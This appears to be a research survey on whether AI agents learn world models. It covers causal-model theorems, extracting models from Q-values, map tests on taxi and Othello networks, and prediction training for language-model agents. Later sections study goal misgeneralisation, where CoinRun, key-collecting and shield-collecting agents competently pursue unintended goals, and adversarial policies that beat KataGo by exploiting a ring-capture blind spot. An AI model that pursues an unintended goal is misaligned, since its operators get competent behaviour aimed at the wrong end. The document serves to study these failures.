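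Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals, using an abstract version of the following example. Suppose the corridor has a buzzer that sounds whenever the lamp is on. An agent that knows how the lamp and buzzer change together after each action can plan for any goal that involves either of them. It doesn't need to know whether the lamp's circuit drives the buzzer or the buzzer's circuit drives the lamp, because the transition probabilities are the same in both cases. But if someone removes the bulb, the agent has to know which drives which to predict whether the buzzer will still sound. The example supports the claim, but the two theorems don't yet apply to the same agents, because the 2024 theorem excludes decisions that change the environment. Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended to such decisions.

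This theorem covers only variables that influence the agent's success, so an agent could be perfectly robust and have no information about an irrelevant lamp. It also excludes tasks where one response is best whatever the environment is like, such as always going right in the original corridor. And an agent that would benefit from a causal model may be unable to learn one. If the lamp and buzzer always change together in its training data, the agent can't learn from that data alone which one drives the other, however long it trains.

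Richens and Everitt present their result as a more precise version of the good regulator theorem, which even a constant response can satisfy. The newer theorems avoid this problem because they depend on how the agent's choices vary across many goals or many changes to its environment. A constant response would fail most of those tests, and the probabilities can be calculated from the pattern of choices that passes them.

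### Agents with a single goal

Most agents in this debate have one goal or a few simple ones, far less than the theorem requires. For some of them, researchers can learn more from the agent's value estimates than from its choices. Many model-free agents learn Q-values, which estimate the total discounted reward from taking an action in a given state and then following the agent's policy.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) introduces P-learning, a method for recovering a transition function from Q-values. Ordinary Q-learning adjusts the Q-values until they are consistent with the environment, whereas P-learning keeps them fixed and adjusts a candidate model of the environment until it is consistent with them.

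In the original corridor, where the switch is reliable, toggling in cell 2 has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The next state must therefore have a value of 0.9, which means it is in cell 2. But cell 2 has that value whether the lamp is on or off, so we can't tell from the Q-values what toggling does to the lamp. If every state also gave its own small bonus, the states would probably all have different values, and we could identify each next state from the Q-values. Letcher and colleagues prove that in a finite, deterministic environment, exact Q-values for a single goal determine the whole transition function for almost all possible reward functions.

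The exceptions matter because a common reward design, 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, can easily give several states the same value. Adding small bonuses doesn't fully fix this. In the worst case, recovery fails once the errors in the Q-values reach half the smallest gap between two states, so with a gap of 0.001, the errors must stay below 0.0005.

When the environment is random, one goal is not generally enough to determine its dynamics. For any number of states from four up, Letcher and colleagues construct environments whose dynamics remain ambiguous under any single reward function, even given the Q-values of every policy at every discount factor. Their general guarantee for random environments requires at least as many goals as there are states, though fewer are enough if each action has only a few possible outcomes.

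The researchers also tested model-free agents, which Richens and colleagues had not done. They trained agents to move the fingertip of a simulated two-jointed arm, called Reacher, to four positions. The agents' Q-values were roughly right, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the extracted model had an error of 0.00012. The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside this model. These policies were nearly optimal in the original simulation, even for a goal of reaching a particular joint velocity, although the original agents had trained only on positions. Across networks of different sizes, those that performed better on the training goals also yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

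This is the strongest evidence so far that training on a handful of goals can produce knowledge well beyond what those goals reward. It also shows that an agent can have knowledge without using it, since the researchers had to extract a model and train a new policy before anything could act on the velocity information. But some of the model's accuracy may have come from the extraction method. In a second environment, where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, the models extracted from an agent trained on position and an agent trained on velocity were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues take this to mean that agents with very different goals can encode similar models, but fitting both models in the same way could also have given them the same errors. Comparing them with models extracted from untrained or badly trained value functions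 would help to separate the two explanations. The correlation with performance already suggests that the agents supply at least part of the information.

### Questioning an agent to find out what its model covers

The extraction procedure can also serve as a test for shallow models. An evaluator can query the agent, reconstruct the transition function its choices imply, and compare that function with the real environment. This requires only the agent's choices, so it works even when the agent's owner keeps the network private. Probes need access to activations, and researchers have to train a new one for each network. Probes also leave some doubt about whether the agent or the probe computed the information recovered. Richens and colleagues argue that querying the agent also avoids a circularity that affects interventions, which a later section discusses.

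An agent that gives bad answers may still have a model. The procedure returns a number whatever the agent does. Given the lamp questions, the always-right agent would go right for every k, and the evaluator would conclude that toggling almost always turns the lamp off. That would be correct if the switch were reliable. The mistake would show up only when the evaluator asked about the other possible next states, because the agent would appear to give each of the eight a probability close to 1. The unused-rules agent would give the same answers, even though it has general rules for all three actions. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss knowledge in an agent that plans badly, and that a probe might find it.

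Good answers are more informative, but mainly about what the agent's knowledge covers. They show that the agent's choices on these goals fit the real probabilities, but not that it consults a model to make those choices, or that it uses the same knowledge on other tasks. They also don't show how the agent organises its knowledge, because a lookup table could produce the same choices as a few general rules.

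According to Letcher and colleagues, the original theorem requires competence at d × n² × m goals, where d is the depth, n is now the number of states and m is the number of actions. For the environment with 20 states and 5 actions, that is 100,000 goals at depth 50. An evaluator could ask fewer questions by repeatedly halving the range of k, as Richens and colleagues suggest. But the number of states is a bigger problem, because an environment with just 20 on-off variables has about a million states, and so about a trillion pairs of states for each action.

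The evaluator also has to list the states, and the agent has to accept goals that refer to them. A web browser has no such list, and an agent trained on a single task may not take goals as inputs. For now, this kind of questioning is practical only for small environments whose dynamics the evaluator already knows, or for spot checks on a few important transitions in larger ones.

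## Training on goal-directed behaviour compared with training on exploration

Because researchers know every rule of a street map or a board game, they can train several networks on the same environment, vary the data or the objective, and check what each network has learned against the rules. Many of these experiments compare training on recordings of an expert pursuing a goal with training on recordings of random behaviour. In the corridor, only the random recordings would show what toggling does.

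### Testing a network's map through its continuations

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that take a sequence of moves and give a probability to each possible next move. A network can nearly always pass the obvious test, whether its most probable move is legal, without having learned the game, as a modified version of Connect-4 shows. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and any column with room left is a legal choice. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that always gives every column the same probability would pick a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

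The test fails because a single move often doesn't distinguish two states. Two street corners might both allow a turn north, but "north, then east" might be possible from only one of them. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, guarantees that for any two states that really differ, some sequence is possible from only one of them. Vafa and colleagues based two measures on this theorem.

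Sequence compression measures whether the network treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state. The researchers take two routes to the same corner, with the same destination still ahead. They sample 30 continuations in which the network assigns every move a probability above 1% after one route, then check whether every move also exceeds 1% after the other route. A single mismatch counts as a failure.

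Sequence distinction measures whether the network tells different states apart. The network separates two states with a continuation if it accepts that continuation from one state and rejects it from the other. Recall is the share of truly separating continuations that the network also uses to separate the states. Precision is the share of the continuations the network uses to separate the states that truly separate them.

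The distinction test mostly measures coverage, while the compression test mostly measures organisation. A network that fails the compression test has different information about the same place depending on how it got there.

### Taxi routes and Othello games

The researchers trained three networks on routes through Manhattan, using records of taxi rides and a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The first network learned from the shortest routes between pickup and drop-off points. The second learned from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic. The third learned from random walks through the same streets. Each training sequence contained an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. The researchers also tested two existing Othello networks, one trained on championship games and the other on random legal games.

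| Training data | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi: shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Taxi: shortest routes with imitated traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Taxi: random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Othello: championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello: random legal games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Standard tests did not reveal these differences. All three taxi networks almost always chose a legal next turn, and a probe could identify the current intersection from their activations more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new trips.

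The networks trained on goal-directed behaviour coped worse when the researchers replaced some of their choices with other legal ones. In the navigation test, the replacement turns always left a way to reach the destination. Replacing 1% of turns at random cut the shortest-route network's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%, while the random-walk network still completed 74% of its routes with three quarters of its turns replaced. In Othello, with 10% of moves replaced, the network trained on championship games produced a fully legal game only 5% of the time, compared with 97% for the network trained on random games.

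Even the random-walk taxi network didn't have a coherent map. Vafa and colleagues drew the map that its routes implied, and found streets that ran in impossible directions or would have needed flyovers. Random errors alone don't explain this, because when they added such errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. The network also scored 100% on compression when tested only one turn ahead, but 50% on longer continuations.

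### Purpose, coverage or quantity

The distinction scores partly reflect what the networks were trained to do. A network with a perfect map that always gives the shortest route would assign almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, and the test would count that turn as a street missing from the network's map. Compression is a fairer test of such a network, because the shortest route from a corner to the destination doesn't depend on how the taxi reached the corner. For the network trained on shortest routes, the compression score of 0.10 is therefore better evidence of a fragmented map than the distinction recall of 0.20, although the compression test is harsh because a single mismatch is enough to fail.

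The detour test also favours the network trained on random walks, because its training data consists almost entirely of detours. The shortest-route network's training data had no examples of a taxi straying from its route. Its failures show that it handles unfamiliar histories badly, and gaps in the training data would cause this problem whether or not the trips had a purpose.

The amount of training data could also explain the difference. The random-walk network trained on 91 million sequences and had 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), while the shortest-route network trained on 2.9 million sequences and had 89 million parameters. The network trained with imitated traffic also had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 31 million sequences, more than ten times as many as the shortest-route network, but it scored about the same, so more data of the same narrow kind made little difference.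 The random-walk network had about three times as many sequences as the imitated-traffic one, so quantity may have contributed, but coverage looks like the main cause. The Othello comparison has no intermediate case like this, and its random games also far outnumbered the championship ones.

These results date from 2024 and come from fairly small networks, each trained from scratch on one kind of sequence. Vafa and co-authors proposed another test in 2025, which a later section covers. A more recent experiment compared the two kinds of training using a pretrained language model and the same number of training examples for each.

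### Planning with blocks and packages

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned copies of Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter open language model from Google, on written plans for two standard planning puzzles. Every action in the plans was legal. In Blocksworld, an arm rearranges blocks into a target stack, and can pick up a block only if the arm is empty and nothing is on top of the block. In Logistics, aeroplanes carry packages between cities.

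The plans came from three sources: a conventional planning program that produced optimal or nearly optimal plans, random walks with the final state of each walk used as its goal, and random walks that could not revisit a state. The three datasets had the same number of plans for each puzzle. The copies solved about 99% of new problems of the size used in training.

Emami and colleagues then stopped each copy partway through a plan and compared the probabilities it gave to every possible next action. They also tested the copies on Blocksworld problems with 6 to 10 blocks, after training them on problems with 3 to 5 blocks.

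| Source of training plans | All legal actions ranked above all illegal ones (3–5 blocks) | Goal reached (6 blocks) | Goal reached (8 blocks) | Every action legal (8 blocks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Random walks without revisits | 36% | 53% | 6% | 14% |
| Planning program | 9% | 59% | 14% | 23% |

The ranking in Logistics was similar, with figures of 82%, 33% and 4%. On this measure, models trained on random walks learned the rules far better than models trained on expert plans, and the number of plans can't explain the difference.

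But a simple probe of a copy's middle or upper layers could tell legal actions from illegal ones almost perfectly, whichever plans the copy had learned from. The copies trained on the planning program's output therefore encoded which actions were legal, even though they gave almost no probability to any legal action except the one they chose. This supports the worry about the taxi networks' distinction scores, since a network can give a legal move a low probability and still encode that it is legal. The copies may not have learned this from the plans, because Gemma had already trained on huge amounts of text and code. The probes also recovered some facts about the state much better than others. They could tell perfectly whether the arm was empty, but did poorly on which block was on which. Emami and colleagues think this may be partly because some facts gave the probes far fewer positive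 examples to learn from.

Emami and colleagues conclude that broader coverage helps models recover the environment's rules. Results on the larger problems complicate this conclusion. Copies trained on plain random walks often kept making legal moves but never reached a goal. Copies trained on the planning program's output reached at least as many goals on average as those trained on walks without revisits, although their results varied widely between training runs.

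One reason may be that "coverage" combines the variety of actions shown from each state with the variety of states reached, and a dataset can be broad in one but narrow in the other. A plain random walk includes many different actions from the same states, including actions that undo the previous one, so it provides a lot of information about which actions are legal. But it tends to stay near where it started, and these walks lasted only two to five steps, while rearranging eight blocks usually takes many more. Banning revisits pushes a walk into new states, but it removes legal actions from the data, because any action that leads back to an earlier state is excluded.

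### Practising many goals

The taxi, Othello and Gemma experiments all trained networks to imitate recorded sequences. Imitating goal-directed behaviour differs from training by reward. An agent that learns from reward produces its own experience, and early in training most of that experience is mistakes. A taxi agent trained this way would take many wrong turns and see where they led, which recordings of shortest routes never show. But reward alone wouldn't directly train it to predict where a turn leads. We therefore can't infer from the imitation results how coherent a map it would learn.

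An earlier reinforcement learning experiment helps to separate the effect of training towards a goal from the effect of how much of the environment the training data covers. *Learning World Models for Unconstrained Goal Navigation* (Duan, Mao and Zhu, 2024) describes simulated robots that learned an explicit model of their environment and practised inside that model. An agent that practises only stacking blocks collects little data on unstacking them, so its model is likely to be wrong about unstacking. The paper's method, MUN, also sends the agent back and forth between milestones from its past experience, such as gripping a block or releasing it.

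MUN's learned models made smaller prediction errors than the rival methods' models. On a three-block stacking task, MUN succeeded more than 95% of the time, compared with around 60% for the others. It also had the highest success rate across 225 combinations of starting point and goal that had not been set during training, including unstacking.

Two of the rival methods sent the agent to a goal and then let it explore freely, with a reward for finding states where an ensemble of models disagreed. MUN's agent had no exploration phase and was always trying to reach some goal, yet it learned a better model. This suggests that pursuing goals does little harm to an agent's model if the goals are varied enough, which fits the theorem of Richens and colleagues about agents with many goals. However, all of these agents trained their models with a separate prediction objective, so the experiment shows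 how coverage affects a model that an agent is already learning, but not whether reward alone would produce one.

### Adding prediction to training on reward

Researchers can also keep the environment the same and change what the agent has to learn about it. Emami and colleagues tried a simple version of this by training some copies of Gemma to write out the state after every action. This did not significantly affect the probes for legal actions, and it improved some rankings and worsened others. It also made the training sequences much longer, and several copies became worse at planning.

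*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) had more success. A language-model agent first acts in its environment while the researchers record what happens. It is then trained by reinforcement learning to predict those results. The agent reads the history and a proposed action, reasons about them, and writes down what it expects to observe next. It mostly earns a reward when a separate model that compares texts judges its prediction close enough in meaning to the real observation. The reward doesn't depend on completing the task.

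The researchers used ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks described in text, and τ²-Bench, where the agent handles customer-service requests. Human judges, who didn't know which model had made each prediction, checked whether the prediction contained everything critical to the task. The share that passed rose from 11% to 67% on ALFWorld and from 13% to 61% on τ²-Bench.

Prediction training also improved the agents' actions. Although they got no reward for completing tasks, their success rate rose from 13.0% to 32.6% on ALFWorld and from 31.9% to 38.8% on τ²-Bench. A control agent trained on the same data for the same amount of time, but rewarded only for answering in the right format, reached 15.1% and 32.2%. Most of the gain therefore came from the prediction objective rather than from the amount of data or practice with the format.

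Agents trained only on task success reached 81.0% on ALFWorld and 38.0% on τ²-Bench, while agents that had practised prediction first reached 87.9% and 43.7%. Success on ALFWorld rose more on out-of-distribution tasks (from 79.2% to 90.1%) than on familiar ones (from 82.1% to 86.7%). We would expect this pattern if training on task success alone had left agents without knowledge they needed in new situations.

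The extra stage of training could still account for some of this difference, because the format-only control's results are reported only before training on task success. The researchers also trained agents on the same transitions to reproduce the exact wording of each observation, then trained them on task success. These agents reached 80.4% on ALFWorld, no better than agents trained on task success alone, so extra data was evidently not enough by itself. But this comparison is also inconclusive, because learning the exact wording had damaged the model, reducing its success rate to 2.8% before the final stage.

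Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TAPO*, avoided collecting any additional data. Their agents trained on task success as usual, but at regular intervals they also learned to predict the observations in the same recorded attempts. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a common training algorithm, this raised success from 66.1% to 73.7% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and from 77.6% to 83.6% on ALFWorld. With a stronger algorithm, the gains were about three points on each. The agents did more learning from each attempt, so the comparison doesn't hold the amount of training fixed. Still, an ordinary agent already sees the result of everything it does. These gains suggest that reward alone leads it to learn less from those results than would be useful. (A later section describes the effect of adding prediction objectives to MuZero.)

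*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, provides the broadest test of transfer. The team trained a 35-billion-parameter model to predict how environments such as command lines, search engines and code repositories would respond to a single action. The model used no tools during this training. The team then tested it directly on seven benchmarks that require many steps and real tool use, and it improved on all of them. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, its success rate rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. Three of the benchmarks covered kinds of task absent from the prediction training, and its scores on those rose by 9 to 11 points.

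The researchers also checked whether the agent's own predictions had improved. They searched its written reasoning on Terminal-Bench for turns where it predicted what would happen, and compared those predictions with the results. Its accuracy rose from 69.9% before training to 78.3% after. These figures cover only the turns where the agent wrote down a prediction, and it may have done so in different situations after training, so they don't measure everything the agent knew. The model was already right about 70% of the time before any dedicated training in prediction, so its earlier training had taught it a lot about how computers behave.

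One task shows how better predictions could lead to better actions. The agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server kept rejecting the list's address as an unknown user. Before prediction training, the agent assumed the server chose a delivery route before checking whether the recipient existed. It kept changing the routing settings until time ran out. After training, it correctly predicted that the check came first, added the address to the server's list of recipients, and completed the task.

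The written prediction came before the action and explains it, which suggests that the agent used its knowledge of the environment, but the prediction may not have caused the action. The developers reported the benchmark gains themselves, comparing one model before and after additional training. Some of the improvement might come from more practice at careful reasoning, an explanation that the format-only control in *Reinforcement World Model Learning* helped to rule out for its smaller agents. The Qwen model's training data also spanned several very different environments, so its broad gains may come as much from that variety as from the prediction objective.

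## How reinforcement-learning agents behave when conditions change

The taxi and Othello networks learned by imitation, whereas reinforcement-learning agents learn from reward. Researchers can find out what these agents have learned by changing their environment after training and watching what they do.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). It used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. The agents trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, too many to complete with one memorised sequence of moves, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

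The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still ran and jumped competently but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations that differ from training. Langosco and colleagues contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. They suggest that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics, and goals to understanding the reward function.

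An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a policy that chose at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may reflect only the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah, Varma and colleagues trained ten agents of their own for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), and these earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible.

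When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agents became much better at going to it. So the network could easily learn about the coin once the training data distinguished it from the right-hand end. In the original levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so a model that ignored the coin would have given the correct value for every state.

The agents' value estimates fit this explanation. Each agent had a critic, which estimates the value of the current state, and an actor, which chooses the actions. The critic gave much higher values near the end of a level, and adding or removing the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, yet the actor went straight through the wall in all 114 cases. The critic had apparently learned to value the wall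 and the actor to go right, so the two parts of the agent had different unintended goals.

In a maze game from Langosco and colleagues, the agent uses keys to open chests and gets a reward only for opening chests. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in its own inventory display. The agent seems to have learned a heuristic that responds to the appearance of a key without representing what keys are for.

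Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields earned no reward, but each one destroyed the next monster to hit the agent. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed every monster and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced situations without monsters and did not make this mistake.

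Researchers built many of these examples to produce the failure, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, so the examples show that it can happen but not how often it does.

### Predicting what an agent will pursue

When two goals fit the training data equally well, something other than the reward determines which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, a preference nobody could have deduced from the reward function.

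Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a way to predict such choices. Their agents saw images of small random mazes and learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. They trained twelve agents on one object each, then trained copies of these agents on a second object, producing 96 more for a total of 108. To test each agent, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which one it reached first. They ran 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some of which had a colour or shape that no agent had trained on.

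Training had placed no constraint on most of these choices, so they could have been erratic. To check, the researchers gave each object a score for each agent, so that a bigger gap in scores meant a stronger preference. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The predictions picked the preferred object 89.73% of the time, leaving out near-ties. (This figure covers 298 agents, because it includes 190 that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in at least one stage.)

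Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour. Agents also kept preferences from earlier goals. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second round of training strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught the agent much less about the second goal's new feature.

Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, reproduces all three patterns with a simple calculation. It assumes that an object's value to the agent is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, and that the agent reaches a lone object of value v with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v)). It then simulates training by gradually raising the goal object's value to a fixed level. It divides the increase between the object's colour and shape in proportion to their salience, meaning how readily the network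 learns to respond to each.

As a simplified example, suppose crosses are twice as salient as red or diamonds, all values start at 0, and training stops when the goal object's value reaches 3.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Red diamond | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

After training on the red cross, a red diamond already has a value of 1 because it is red. The second stage only has to add 2, which red and diamond share equally. The cross keeps its value because nothing in the second stage reduces it. Red ends up with a higher value, and diamond with a lower one, than if training had used the red diamond alone.

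The full method also allows training on one feature to affect the value of another. With 57 fitted numbers shared by all 298 agents, it correctly predicted the preferred object 87.71% of the time. A version that considered only the last stage of training was correct 77.28% of the time. A version that ignored the order of the stages was correct 87.10% of the time, so the content of the training mattered much more than its order. When the researchers fitted the method only to agents with one stage of training, it still generalized to agents with two. Its prediction error for those agents was 0.185, about half the 0.378 that comes from treating every outcome as equally likely.

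The agents preferred shape to colour only on average. In the fitted model, crosses, rings and pluses were more salient than any colour, but diamonds were less salient than red or blue, and the agent trained on a red diamond responded mostly to red. The yellow-gem result therefore contradicts this preference less than it seems to, although the two experiments also used different networks and objects.

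These results are about which features of an object attract an agent. The mazes always worked the same way, so the tests reveal little about whether the agents had a structural model of movement. Brown and Young also used one network design, one learning algorithm and one training run per sequence of goals.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

A failure at the board game Go shows that an agent can have a gap in its understanding of a basic concept even when it has the right goal and plays better than any human. Players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses these outputs to explore possible continuations.

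In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program only to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million steps per move. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to build a large ring of stones, which the adversary then surrounds and captures. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

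A human can exploit the weakness without a computer's help. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

KataGo's search applies the rules of Go exactly, so the agent has a perfect transition function without having to learn one. It still mispredicts what will happen, and the cause seems to be that its network wrongly estimates whether a ring-shaped group is safe. More search helps by replacing some of the network's estimates with calculation, but even a very large search didn't fix the problem.

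KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with these rings. The new networks defended well against the original adversary, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new adversaries that beat them (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). One of these, which again won by capturing a ring, beat a May 2024 network in 56% of games, even though the network searched 65,536 steps per move.

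The researchers then tried a more thorough defence. In each of nine rounds, an adversary looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against it. The final version could beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new one, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended network, won 81% of games at 512 search steps per move. Replacing KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes images in a very different way, didn't remove the weakness either.

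The successful attacks differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. To a human player these differences are minor, and every version is about equally easy to defend against. The defended networks handled the versions they had practised but failed on others, which suggests that they learned a collection of local fixes rather than the general rule that a ring can be captured like any other group. This is unusually good behavioural evidence about how the networks' knowledge is organised, because the researchers varied the details while the underlying concept stayed the same. It is weak evidence about ordinary play, since the adversaries had trained specifically to find failures. Tseng and colleagues think self-play may be the cause, because an agent that plays only copies of itself may never meet an opponent that exploits their shared mistake.

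### Agents that explore, remember and adapt

In other experiments, agents trained by reward look much less shallow. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026) studies model-free agents in ForageWorld, a simulated landscape of 96 by 96 squares. The agent sees only its immediate surroundings and has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Food comes in scattered patches that run out as the agent eats and refill slowly. When the agent dies, it starts again in a new landscape, so it can't rely on a map learned during training.

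In each new landscape, the agent first made a series of loops, leaving its starting point in a new direction each time and then returning. After covering most of the area, it switched to moving directly between the food patches it had found. Exploring had earned it no reward except by helping it survive. The researchers fitted a statistical model to its choices of which patch to revisit and found that the agent favoured patches it had visited recently and those that had yielded more food. A decoder trained on the network's internal activity could predict the agent's position at least 50 to 100 steps ahead.

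The agent clearly kept a state representation, meaning information about where things were. It is less certain whether it also had a model of how patches change. It preferred recently visited patches, which is a little odd if it had learned that food takes time to grow back. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest that its memory of those patches may have been clearer. The decoder's success at predicting the agent's future position is also ambiguous, since an agent following a fixed habit would be predictable too. The researchers note that behaviour alone can hardly distinguish planning from a simple heuristic.

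Besides rewarding these agents, the researchers trained the network to track its own position, and they found that this added objective encouraged the complex behaviour. The landscapes were new, but the same program generated them all, so they were not out-of-distribution in the way that a CoinRun level with a moved coin is.

Shah and colleagues tested an agent that could adapt to a new task within a single episode. In a three-dimensional world full of obstacles, it had to visit several coloured spheres in the right order, which changed between episodes. During training, an expert partner often demonstrated the order and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order, and continue alone. It did this in unfamiliar worlds without further training.

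The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always went to the wrong sphere. The agent kept following it and was repeatedly penalized, even though its observations included its past rewards. It scored far worse than it would have by acting at random. The agent could cope with changes in the layout and the correct order, which had both varied throughout training. But its partner had always been right in training, so it had never needed to check whether the partner was going the right way. Varied training seems to make agents adaptable mainly to the kinds of change they saw in training.

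### One failure, several explanations

Shah and colleagues interpret the shield-collecting agent as having the wrong goal, but its behaviour has other possible explanations. The agent's network might not register whether any monsters are left. It might register that they have gone but contain a false rule, such as "more monsters will soon arrive", which would make stocking up on shields sensible. Or the agent might have the right goal and accurate knowledge but plan badly, for example by always heading for the nearest useful-looking object.

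Another of their cases is equally ambiguous. An agent earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. As it got better at chopping, it wiped out the trees in most copies of its environment, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. The researchers describe its goal as chopping trees as fast as possible. But an agent whose goal was to collect as much wood as possible in the long run, and which had not yet learned how trees grow back, would have done the same.

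Sometimes a detail of the environment suggests a test. The shield collector can carry at most ten shields, so with a full load it has no reason to pick up another, whatever it expects the monsters to do. If it kept going for shields anyway, a wrong rule about monsters would not explain the behavior.

More often, it takes several tests to separate the explanations. Suppose an agent in the corridor receives the goal "enter cell 4 with the lamp off", starts with the lamp on, and walks straight into cell 4. Here are four agents that would do this:

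- The wrong-goal agent knows everything about the corridor but heads for cell 4 whatever goal it receives.
- The missing-variable agent has no record of the lamp.
- The wrong-rule agent tracks the lamp, but in its model toggling does nothing.
- The poor planner knows everything but considers only one move at a time, and goes right if no single move achieves the goal.

In the last test below, cell 4 is locked while the lamp is on, and we add this fact to the model of every agent that can represent it.

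| Agent | Turn the lamp off | From cell 2, enter cell 1 if the lamp is on and cell 4 if it is off | Enter cell 4 when the lamp locks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Missing variable | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Wrong rule | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Poor planner | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The four agents have different patterns of results, but no single test separates them all. The locked cell is useful because it makes reaching the suspected wrong goal depend on the lamp. An agent that toggles the lamp to get into cell 4 must have modeled the lamp all along.

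Real agents are harder to test because researchers can't simply add a fact to a trained network. They have to rely on changes the agent can perceive or learn about, and each kind has its own difficulties.

An agent that has learned to go to a place will still go there when the reward moves, whereas one that has memorised a route will get lost when its starting point moves. Langosco and colleagues used this difference to build a measure that compares how well two hypotheses explain a path: that the agent was pursuing some goal, or that it was responding in a fixed way to whatever was in front of it. On paths they had scripted themselves, the measure gave a 99.99% probability of goal pursuit both to paths towards the goal's old location and to paths towards the correct goal, and 7% to those of a policy that was lost away from its usual route. The measure therefore detects whether an agent is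 pursuing a goal, but not whether the goal is the right one. It also becomes impractical to compute in large environments.

If researchers change an environment's transitions, for example by secretly reversing the controls, even an agent with a perfect model of the old controls will fail at first. An agent with fixed weights and no memory, like those in CoinRun, can never recover. The failure therefore isn't evidence of what the agent knew before. A more informative test is to let the agent discover one change and see how much of its other behavior changes as a result. After finding a blocked passage, an agent that plans with a transition model can immediately change every route that used the passage. An agent that only stores a value for each action has to relearn those values from experience, one state after another.

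Blocking the usual route tests whether an agent can find another, much as the forced turns tested the taxi networks. But an agent trained in thousands of mazes may get around walls with a heuristic, such as following them. A stronger test uses a layout where the heuristic leads to a dead end and the agent can reach its goal only by first moving away from it. Even then, the agent might succeed by using a better heuristic. A later section covers research that looked for more direct evidence of planning inside agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

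Giving an agent new goals in the same environment is the most direct test of coverage, provided that the new goals depend on parts of the environment that the old ones did not. However, many agents can't take a goal as an input, so researchers have to retrain them. Shah and colleagues propose that a network counts as capable of a task if it learns the task quickly compared with a network trained from scratch. Fast learning suggests that the network already had the relevant knowledge, but doesn't prove it, because the retraining might have supplied what was missing.

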